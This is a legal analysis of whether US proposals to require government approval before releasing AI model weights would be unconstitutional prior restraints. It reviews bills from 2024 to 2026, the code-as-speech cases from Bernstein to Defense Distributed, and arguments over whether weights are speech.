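# The Prior Restraint Objection to Licensing the Release of AI Model Weights

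## What is the prior restraint objection, and which licensing proposals does it target?

The prior restraint objection is a legal argument against laws that would require AI developers to get government approval before publishing a model's weights. A prior restraint is a government order or rule that stops speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. US courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, which forbids laws abridging the freedom of speech or of the press. Those who raise the objection argue that publishing weights is speech, that requiring approval first is a prior restraint on it, and that courts would therefore strike down the requirement.

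No US court appears to have ruled on the prior restraint objection to licensing the release of model weights. The objection gained practical importance on December 3, 2026, when Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act. The bill would create a licensing regime by forbidding the release of an advanced AI model until the government approves it.

### Model weights and open release

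A large language model is a long calculation. Its architecture sets out the steps, and its weights are the numbers used in those steps, often hundreds of billions of them. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them to improve the model's output. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file, the architecture and enough computing power can run the model.

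The leading American companies have mostly kept their models' weights private. Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that they run their models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, gives the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026.

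A company that hosts a model keeps control of it. The company can refuse requests, change the model, cut off a customer or switch the model off for everybody. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 after a Commerce Department letter demanded an export license, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Publishing the weights ends that control, because copies spread to computers the developer doesn't know about and nobody can recall them. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or jailbreaking (wording prompts to defeat the safeguards), according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

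This irreversibility makes the legal dispute hard. Supporters of licensing can point out that a government can keep dangerous weights out of circulation only before they are released. But American law also restricts government control of speech most strictly at that stage.

### Prior restraint and the levels of scrutiny

The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1931. A 1925 Minnesota law let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Jay Near and his partner published the *Saturday Press*, an abusive and antisemitic Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. A county prosecutor sued under the law, and a state court permanently barred the two men from publishing a paper of that kind.

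The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes judged the order by its practical effect. If Near published again, he would risk contempt of court unless he could satisfy a judge that what he printed was true and that he printed it with good motives. Hughes regarded this as censorship. He held that the proper remedy for abuse of the press was punishment after publication, through libel suits by the officials or criminal prosecution by the state.

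Requiring approval before publication, rather than punishing unlawful speech afterwards, changes who has to act and who is harmed by delay. When the state punishes afterwards, the public has already seen the material, and the state must persuade a court that the speaker broke the law. Under an approval system, the speaker must stay silent until an official approves the material, so an official who is slow or overcautious suppresses speech without having to prove anything.

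Hughes allowed exceptions. He wrote that a government might stop the publication of troop ships' sailing dates in wartime, and he also mentioned obscenity and incitement to violence. The rule is therefore a presumption that a government can in principle overcome, though the Court called it a heavy one in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Anyone who defends a license for weights on national security grounds has to argue that releasing some weights falls under the same exception as publishing those sailing dates.

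Courts also apply different tests to laws that burden speech. The hardest to pass is strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Courts mostly apply it to laws that single out speech for its content, and few such laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to burden no more speech than necessary. It governs content-neutral laws, which apply regardless of what is said. The classic example is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law against burning draft cards, even as applied to a man who burned his in protest. A law that burdens no speech needs only a rational link to a legitimate purpose, and almost every law passes this test.

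These tests overlap with the presumption against prior restraints but are distinct from it. Whether the presumption applies depends on when the government controls the speech, while the choice of test depends mainly on why the law controls it.

### The objection, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Publishing model weights is speech that the First Amendment protects.
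2. A duty to get government approval before publishing weights is a prior restraint on that speech.
3. The government cannot meet the burden that the Constitution places on a prior restraint of this kind.
4. The duty is therefore void, at least where it applies to the publication of weights.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, so a defender of licensing has to reject one of them.

The objection depends most on Premise 1, which commentators dispute. Earlier court rulings on encryption code, DVD code and gun files are relevant to it, as is the debate over whether weights resemble the code in those cases. Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any license for them regardless.

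Premise 2 also draws on the code cases, above all *Bernstein*, in which a federal appeals panel treated an export license for encryption code as a prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion. Premise 2 depends on premise 1. The government already licenses many dangerous things before anyone may use or sell them, and Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, propose some of those schemes as templates for AI: Federal Aviation Administration certification of aircraft types, staged approval of drugs, and safety requirements for nuclear plants. Aircraft certification is not considered a prior restraint, because building an aircraft is not speech. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Yet they also discuss limits on the release of open models as an "administrative prior restraint", so they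 evidently expect a court to hear the argument.

Premise 3 concerns whether a court could uphold a licensing law even if weights are protected speech. That would depend on which test the court applied, how strong the evidence of danger was, and procedural details such as deadlines and access to a judge.

The objection applies only to restrictions on publication, though opponents of AI regulation sometimes present it as broader. A rule about training a model, or about using one inside the company that built it, doesn't stop anyone from publishing, so a challenger would need a different argument against it. A court could also uphold a licensing law for hosted models and strike down the same law as applied to open weights.

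### From the 2024 consultation to the 2026 framework

US proposals differ greatly in how closely they match the arrangement the objection describes. The important details are who must get permission, from whom, for which activities, and whether those activities include publishing weights.

**The Commerce Department's consultation (2024).** In early 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, collected public comments on the risks and benefits of open weights and on suitable policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI prompted the consultation, as *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) noted. The consultation imposed no duties, but it put restrictions aimed specifically at open weights on the official agenda and drew constitutional objections. The Abundance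 Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing or using open models. Civil-liberties groups also filed comments. In its July 2024 report, the agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government gather evidence and keep the ability to act later.

**California's SB 1047 (2024)** would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits. The *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's paper on a later bill, recounts that SB 1047 would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models. The bill would have applied to open-weight models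 above the size threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

SB 1047 is a borderline case for the objection. Developers would have certified their own compliance and could have released weights without an official's approval. If a developer judged wrongly, the attorney general could have sued, which is much more like the punishment after publication that *Near* allows than like a license. The bill still raises some prior restraint concern, because the attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, and Near faced an injunction against publishing. A developer unsure what counts as an unreasonable risk might also have held back a model that the law would have permitted. This chilling effect is a real First Amendment concern, but it is distinct from prior restraint.

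**The AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025).** In its last days, the Biden administration issued an export rule for advanced chips and model weights. Export controls require a license to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. The rule would generally have required companies to apply to the Commerce Department before exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than a set amount of computation. It exempted published weights, and *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls*, a summary posted at the time, lists this exemption among the rule's main features. Commerce reasoned that, for the moment, the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a license outweighed the risks.

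The exemption was awkward as security policy. *The open weight paradox*, a forum essay, likens the result to guarding a factory whose blueprints are already on the internet. But the exemption avoided the prior restraint objection, because it left developers free to publish. The Trump administration began rescinding the whole rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

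**The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025).** Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced this bill in September 2025, and the objection fits it much more closely. It would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy a covered system without meeting the program's obligations. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by the security company ObjectSecurity. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) expressly defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, a point other proposals leave open. It requires developers to participate in testing, which is less than requiring them to win approval. But a developer could not lawfully post weights until it had satisfied the federal program, and a challenger would surely call that a prior restraint.

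President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The order disclaims any mandatory licensing requirement. As written, it does not require developers to get permission before publishing weights, so the prior restraint objection does not apply to it.

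The voluntary framework of August 2026 reportedly leaves out open models altogether. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and the industry had campaigned against them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed with the industry that a ban would be a terrible idea but rejected the exemption. It argued that a company should have to reduce its model's risks whether or not it makes the business decision to publish the weights. Such a duty would resemble SB 1047 more than a license, provided that the company did not have to wait for an official's permission.

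### The bills now on the table

Congress moved further than the White House in the second half of 2026. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, three bills that were more developed were in circulation. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and would allow the government to block dangerous ones.

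**The MONITOR Act** fits the objection most closely. In a December 3 release carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff's office presented it as oversight for the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations, rather than government staff, would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, federal practice has moved somewhat away from the voluntary review promised in the June order. Posting weights on the internet is a release in the ordinary sense of the word, so the approval requirement would cover it unless the bill made an exception.

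**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. The announcement of its outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." The announcement does not mention open weights. The draft itself would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain in capability. The prior restraint objection does not apply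 to this limit or to the testing of models for internal use, because both regulate development.

If the government does nothing, a developer who needs a license must wait, whereas one who faces only a possible veto may go ahead. The veto is therefore a lighter burden on speech, but it can still be a prior restraint, since the Court in *Near* struck down an order against one particular publication. The SAFE draft combines such a veto with compulsory testing and binding standards, so a developer under it might in practice have to wait about as long as an applicant for a license.

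**The FRONTIER Act** requires the least of developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced the original version in July 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later substantial modification. The definition covers open-weight and closed models alike. Developers of frontier models would have to produce transparency and incident reports. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. None of these duties requires developers to get official approval before publishing a model.

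The original bill included an emergency authority. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. An emergency order can work against a hosted model at any time, because the company can switch the model off. Once weights are public, an order can still bind the developer, but it cannot retrieve the copies. Even under the mildest of the three bills, the government would have to act before publication to keep open weights out of circulation.

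## What did the courts decide about encryption code, DVD code and gun files?

The objection relies on a few cases about publishing computer code. The first came from the 1990s, when the US government classed encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. Later cases concerned a program that unlocked DVDs and files for printing guns. None involved model weights. Most of the judges accepted that code can be speech, but no challenger won a lasting appellate ruling that struck down a restriction.

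Several of these cases depend on the difference between source code and object code. Source code is a program as people write and read it, in a language such as C. A compiler translates it into object code, the form that a computer runs.

### Bernstein and the license for Snuffle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into an output from which nobody can recover the input. Bernstein thought this absurd, and Snuffle, which he built around a hash function, showed how easily one could become an encryption system. He described his method in an academic paper, in less than four printed pages of C source code, and in English instructions that restated the code.

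Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish this work. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to "export" any of the three documents. It gave up its claim over the paper only in June 1995, after he had sued. Under rules the Commerce Department issued in late 1996, "export" included posting encryption code online where people abroad could reach it, but generally not publishing the same code in a printed book.

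District Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech, and in December she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton had meanwhile moved regulation of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules. Patel struck them down in August 1997 and barred the government from enforcing them, but suspended her order while the government appealed.

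In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the lower court's ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) wrote the majority opinion, which contains two holdings that later arguments about AI often treat as one.

The first is that source code can be expression. Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines. Cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations, because they can state a method more precisely in code than in English. Experts had said this in declarations that Bernstein filed, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

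The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot use source code until someone compiles it. She also rejected the idea that expression loses its protection if it has even a slight function. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not allow the government to license speech.

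She limited this holding to encryption source code as cryptographers use it, and wrote that much software is surely not expressive. She gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and nobody had shown that cryptographers use it to express ideas. The panel left in place a court order that also covered object code, but only because it could not separate the valid parts of the regulations from the invalid ones.

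The second holding concerns the license, which officials could refuse whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The rules gave them no further guidance. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. The rules required only that an internal appeal end "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. Fletcher concluded that the scheme was an invalid prior restraint because it let the government silence a scientist indefinitely without clear criteria. A license with narrow criteria, firm deadlines and access to a court would present a different case.

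Two of her footnotes matter for AI licensing. All three judges agreed that the government's purpose was irrelevant to the prior restraint question, so the government could not avoid prior restraint scrutiny by showing that it cared only about what the code did. But the government had never argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, so the panel had no reason to apply the national security exception, which *Near* illustrated with the publication of troop ships' sailing dates.

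Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He regarded source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought exporting it was more like conduct than speech. He wrote that most people who obtain such code want to run it and few can read it. Nelson therefore concluded that Bernstein could not have the whole scheme struck down but might still challenge its application to his own academic work. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but acknowledged that Nelson's point about function was valid, and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

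### How Bernstein ended

The panel's ruling never took effect. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that its rules would stay in force until the court issued a formal mandate, and the government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of judges. Chief Judge Hug granted the rehearing and withdrew the panel's opinion on September 30, 1999 (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999).

A withdrawn opinion binds no court, but judges may still find its reasoning persuasive. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, called this one "illuminating" in a 2026 opinion, which Flores (2026) reproduces in *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time*.

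The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules for publicly available encryption source code. Both sides then advised the Ninth Circuit to return the case to the district court, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (EFF 2000). The Ninth Circuit did so in April, and Bernstein later amended his complaint to challenge the relaxed rules.

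Accounts differ on the date of the final ruling and the grounds for it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that Patel ruled for the government on July 8, 2003, because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury that lets a person sue. The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* gives the same ground but dates the ruling July 28. Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, attributes the dismissal to ripeness, the rule that a dispute must be concrete enough to decide.

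Patel did not decide whether the relaxed rules were constitutional. Bernstein's press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), quotes her as relying on the government's "repeated assurances" that he could continue his work. She added that he could return to court if he faced a concrete threat of enforcement.

The Ninth Circuit covers California, where most of the leading American AI developers have their headquarters. A developer suing there could quote Fletcher's opinion, but no judge would have to follow it.

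### Karn, Junger and Corley

Other courts reviewed similar restrictions and gave code less protection. They mostly asked why the government was restricting the code, whereas Fletcher asked how the licensing system worked.

In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), the engineer Philip Karn wanted to export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a disk containing source code printed in the book. The State Department allowed the book to be exported but classified the disk as a munition. Judge Charles Richey, of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech. He found that the government was restricting the disk because of what the code could make a computer do, regardless of the ideas it expressed, so he treated the rule as content-neutral. He applied intermediate scrutiny under *O'Brien* and ruled for the government.

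Richey's decision binds no other court. After encryption licensing moved to the Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back, and the government again asked for dismissal in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Second Motion*.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned the same encryption rules as *Bernstein*. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people export encryption code overwhelmingly so that others can use it to encrypt. The Sixth Circuit reversed. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

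In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit went further than *Bernstein* by protecting source code because programmers could use it to exchange ideas, whereas Fletcher had relied on evidence about how cryptographers used it. But the Sixth Circuit also chose intermediate scrutiny, under which the government may rely on a program's function to justify restricting it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the license requirement passed that test. *Junger* is binding in the Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio and Michigan, but only in holding that source code is protected and that intermediate scrutiny applies.

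*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, for posting the program. They sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing tools that defeat such protections, and won an injunction against posting DeCSS or linking to it.

In *Corley*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, considered whom a programmer addresses through code. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Flores*, it held that commands to a computer are never protected speech, while a message to the program's user may or may not be. Code that one programmer shares with another can convey information, and the court treated such code as protected whether it was source code or object code. *Corley* is therefore the best appellate authority for a developer whose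 files are hard for people to read.

Applying intermediate scrutiny, the court still upheld the law and the injunction against Corley, because the law targeted the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt DVDs, and that capacity was not speech. *Corley* shows that a court can accept code as speech and still forbid its publication. It is weaker support for a licensing regime, because Corley had not needed an official's permission to publish. Congress had banned the conduct in advance, and a judge had found a violation before forbidding anything.

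### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, publishes files for making guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2013 the State Department warned that posting the files online might be an export that required prior approval. The company removed them and later sued, calling the requirement a prior restraint. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have let it publish while the case continued.

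The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, upheld the denial of that order in September 2016. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech or whether the license was a prior restraint, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage. It accepted that the company was suffering irreparable harm, but gave more weight to national security, because files released during the lawsuit would spread worldwide and nobody could recall them. Judge Edith Jones dissented. She would have applied strict scrutiny, and she thought the scheme was probably unconstitutional, partly because of its weak procedures and limited court review.

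The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records, but that was not a ruling on who was right. The lower court majority's reasoning could help the government in a dispute over model weights, which are as hard to recall as gun files. A developer might have a good constitutional argument and still have to wait through years of litigation before publishing.

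The federal case settled in mid-2018, when the State Department agreed to let the company publish and to pay part of its legal costs. The settlement set no precedent, and several states immediately sued to stop it. A federal judge in Seattle blocked it the day before the planned release, mainly because the department had not followed the required administrative procedures.

New Jersey's attorney general separately ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing the files for the state's residents. In November 2018 the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient had a gun manufacturer's license. The company challenged both measures, again alleging prior restraint among other claims. The district court dismissed the complaint because it gave too little detail about the files, and offered the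 company a chance to add more. The company appealed instead.

On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal. In her opinion, Judge Cheryl Krause first distinguished coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all, from protection, which is whether the government may then restrict it anyway. She held that code can be covered, but that a challenger must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover code whose purpose and use are purely functional.

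Courts in the circuit must now examine the facts of each case. They must consider the code's technical form, including whether it is source or object code, and how people use it. They must also consider who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score because a score cannot carry out a purely functional task. She also found the capacity to teach something insufficient, since robbing a bank also teaches people how to rob one. Defense Distributed had argued that its files were protected simply as information, citing a Supreme Court statement that creating and sharing information is speech. Krause replied that the statement was not part of the Court's holding. She thought a closer comparison was aeronautical charts, which convey information but have been treated by courts as products.

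The complaint failed this test in two ways. It did not explain which files the New Jersey law covered, and it even listed text files about federal gun statutes, which the law plainly did not cover. It also asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value without explaining what any of them communicated. Krause therefore did not decide whether the gun files were speech, and neither she nor the district court ruled on the prior restraint claim.

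Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the decision improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. But Wilson told Courthouse News that the court had purposefully evaded the question. A better-prepared plaintiff could avoid his company's mistake by describing the files and offering evidence of how people use them, much as Bernstein did.

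The Third Circuit declined to rehear the case on April 10, 2026, so the decision binds federal courts in its territory. Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court on August 10. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response, which it normally does before agreeing to hear a case. The state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December the Court had not decided whether to take the case.

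Even if the Supreme Court takes the case, it might not rule on code. The first issue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) is a disagreement between the Third and Fifth Circuits over which court should have heard the lawsuit.

*Junger*, the broadest of these rulings, protected only source code and left the government room to restrict it. The slogan "code is speech", which advocates often draw from these cases, therefore overstates all of them.

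| Case | Result and current force | What it lends the objection | What it lends licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (Ninth Circuit panel, 1999) | Struck down the encryption license; withdrawn, so persuasive only | A license to publish source code can be a prior restraint whatever its purpose | The faults lay in discretion and procedure; no ruling on object code |
| *Karn* (district court, 1996) | Upheld the license for a disk of code; binds no other court | Assumed that source code is speech | Treated the license as content-neutral and upheld it |
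| *Junger* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Protected source code and sent the case back; binding in the circuit | Source code is protected without proof of how people use it | Only intermediate scrutiny applies |
| *Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | Upheld the ban on posting DeCSS; binding in the circuit | Object code can be speech too | The government may restrict code for what it does |
| *Defense Distributed* (Fifth Circuit, 2016) | Refused a preliminary injunction; no ruling on free speech | The dissent thought the license probably unconstitutional | Irreversible release can justify keeping a license in force during a lawsuit |
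| *Defense Distributed* (Third Circuit, 2026) | Upheld dismissal; binding in the circuit, with a Supreme Court petition pending | Code used to express ideas can be covered | The challenger must show expression; purely functional code is not covered |

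## Are model weights speech?

No court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech. A court could not simply apply the rulings from the code cases, because those cases all involved files that people wrote or designed, and nobody writes model weights.

### The case against protection

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks *Bernstein* shows only that code can be speech. In his view, a court must still ask whether people use a particular piece of code as they use other forms of communication. He thinks the First Amendment should apply when the code's expressive role outweighs its functional one.

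He gives two reasons why weights fail this test. People distribute them mainly so that computers can perform inference, or apply the model to new input, and people cannot read them. To show how weights differ from source code, he printed a toy model's code beside its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python, a programming language, can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot say what the list of numbers means.

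A defender of protection might answer that engineers still learn something from having the weights. Rozenshtein replies with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger*. Suppose someone has designed a new padlock and wants to explain how it works. The best way may be to hand one over and let the other person take it apart. If code is speech because it conveys ideas about programming, then the padlock is speech too, and so is everything else, since any object or act conveys information about itself. Kerr's passage also contains the bank-robbery comparison that the Third Circuit used in 2026, so at least one appeals court has accepted much the same objection.

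The padlock example refutes the claim that weights are speech because they reveal how the model works, but not the claim that they carry information about something else, such as the language in the training data.

In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) also argue that model weights are almost never any human being's expression, because an automated process produces them. They also apply a test the Supreme Court has used for expressive conduct, which asks whether someone intended to convey a particular message and whether the audience would probably understand it. They think raw weights fail both parts.

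Salib and colleagues also argue that a safety rule restricts weights because of what they enable people to do, regardless of what they might express. They compare such a rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it prevents protesters from burning effigies. This argument would help the government even if weights were speech, because a law's purpose affects which test a court applies.

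*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise concludes that sharing weights is conduct, because people do not use weights to communicate with each other.

The lawyer Michel Paradis gives the most direct reply in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis (2024)). He answers the authorship argument by pointing out that people decide what a model learns from, even though a machine does the learning. On readability, he notes that almost all electronic speech is unreadable in its raw form. Nobody can read the marks on a CD without a player, but courts still protect the music. In its comment to the Commerce Department, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, cites a similar passage from *Corley*, in which the Second Circuit said that a novel written entirely in 1s and 0s would have the same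 protection as one written in English (CDT (2024)).

The comparison is imperfect because decoding the novel returns the text its author wrote, while running a language model returns different text for each prompt, much of which nobody at the company wrote or foresaw. Paradis accepts that language models transform their source material far more than ordinary compression does, but argues that existing doctrine does not make protection depend on this. The Supreme Court did say in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) that speech needs no clear message to be protected, because otherwise Jackson Pollock's abstract paintings would lose protection.

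### Does readability matter?

An invented example, which comes from none of these authors, can test the readability argument. Suppose an economist fits a formula to house sales in a town and publishes the result:

price in dollars = 50,000 + 3,000 × floor area in square meters − 1,000 × age in years

The three numbers are weights. A fitting procedure set them so that the formula's estimates come close to the recorded prices, much as training sets the weights of a language model. A computer can use them to estimate the price of any house. Anyone can also read them as a finding that an extra square meter goes with a price $3,000 higher, and an extra year of age with a price $1,000 lower. An article that reports this finding is plainly speech.

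A language model with 7 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up about 14 gigabytes. Someone who read one weight per second without stopping would need more than 220 years to finish, and would learn nothing about what the model can do.

Two of the arguments against protection apply equally to both files, because no human wrote the economist's numbers either, and a computer can run them too. So neither fact is enough to deny protection, and lack of authorship looks like the weaker argument.

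Size does not explain the difference either. A genetic study may publish a million coefficients, one for each DNA variant. Nobody reads them all, but a biologist can look up a single variant and learn how strongly it is associated with a disease. Each coefficient corresponds to something named, as does each number in the house-price formula, whereas a single weight in a language model usually has no meaning that anyone can state apart from the other weights.

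The purpose of publication also differs. The economist's readers want to know what affects house prices, and few will run the formula, whereas most people who download a language model want to run it. Readability is therefore best treated as evidence of how people use a file, which fits the Third Circuit's case-by-case approach. On this view, no particular number of weights separates speech from non-speech, and Rozenshtein himself accepts that code lies on a spectrum with no clear dividing line.

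Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained model do, complicates the question of whether weights are speech. In 2024, Salib and colleagues noted that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing even to begin explaining a medium-sized model. Researchers can now link some patterns of activity inside a model to recognizable concepts, and can change the model's behavior by strengthening or weakening those patterns.

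These results make it harder to say that weights are meaningless. But researchers find much of this meaning by observing the model as it runs, and nobody deliberately put it there. A biologist can also learn a great deal from a DNA sample, though the sample is not a message from anyone. Interpretability therefore strengthens the claim that weights are speech mainly when researchers exchange them for study. A scientist who publishes a small model so that colleagues can check a claim about its inner workings is using weights much as Bernstein used source code, and could offer the same kind of expert evidence. The case is weaker for a company that releases a model for general use, even if some of the people who download it are researchers.

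### Weights as scientific communication

The argument that weights are a form of scientific communication follows the encryption cases most closely. In March 2024, CDT and the software organization Mozilla led a joint letter to the Commerce Department warning that export controls on published weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The letter, which Rozenshtein quotes, cited the cases that protect source code.

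The Abundance Institute compared weights to object code instead. It relied on Judge Patel's first *Bernstein* ruling, which compared code to the roll of a player piano. The roll instructs a machine and no musician needs to read it, but the music on it is still protected. Patel added that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are also speech, though they are often purely functional.

The district court's ruling in *Bernstein* is weak authority for weights, because the appeals panel gave no opinion on object code. Rozenshtein calls the district court's view of object code mistaken and says that later courts have avoided repeating it. He overstates the second point, since *Corley* also protected object code that one programmer shares with another. Even so, the district court's comparison of object code to a player-piano roll fits weights poorly, because a roll produces the tune that a composer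 wrote, and weights contain no such fixed work.

Rozenshtein also considers whether weights might be protected as scientific data, like seismograph readings, which mean little to most people. He answers that people use seismograph readings to describe the world but use weights mainly to make a computer do something.

In June 2026, EFF argued that "code is still speech" after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It conceded that AI models raise new questions, but said that limiting access to them causes the same constitutional problems as the old limits on encryption. Anthropic had not published their weights, so the dispute concerned access to a hosted service. EFF's argument therefore more directly supports a right to use AI than a right to publish weights.

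The scientific argument is strongest for small research models, most of which would probably be exempt from a license that applied only to advanced models. A developer of a covered model would have to show that its own release communicates something to other researchers.

### Weights as a model of language

Paradis makes a bolder claim that does not depend on treating weights as code. He divides an AI system into inputs, outputs, algorithms and the model itself. The algorithms are instructions, and he accepts that courts would let the government regulate them under intermediate scrutiny. He sees the weights as data, which in a language model describe a body of human speech that people selected to represent the world in a certain way. He concludes that the weights are "pure speech" and that laws aimed at them must pass strict scrutiny.

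He gives the example of two models, one trained only on Fox News transcripts and the other only on MSNBC transcripts. They would give starkly different answers, so each set of weights must contain something like a point of view. China's government audits both the training data and the models' answers, so it evidently agrees that models can carry ideas.

CDT takes a similar position. It concedes that weights are not code and that nobody can understand them directly, and warns that courts may treat this as an important difference from the encryption cases. But it says weights are arguably more expressive than encryption software, because they reflect a vast amount of human language or imagery and users can draw expressive content from them.

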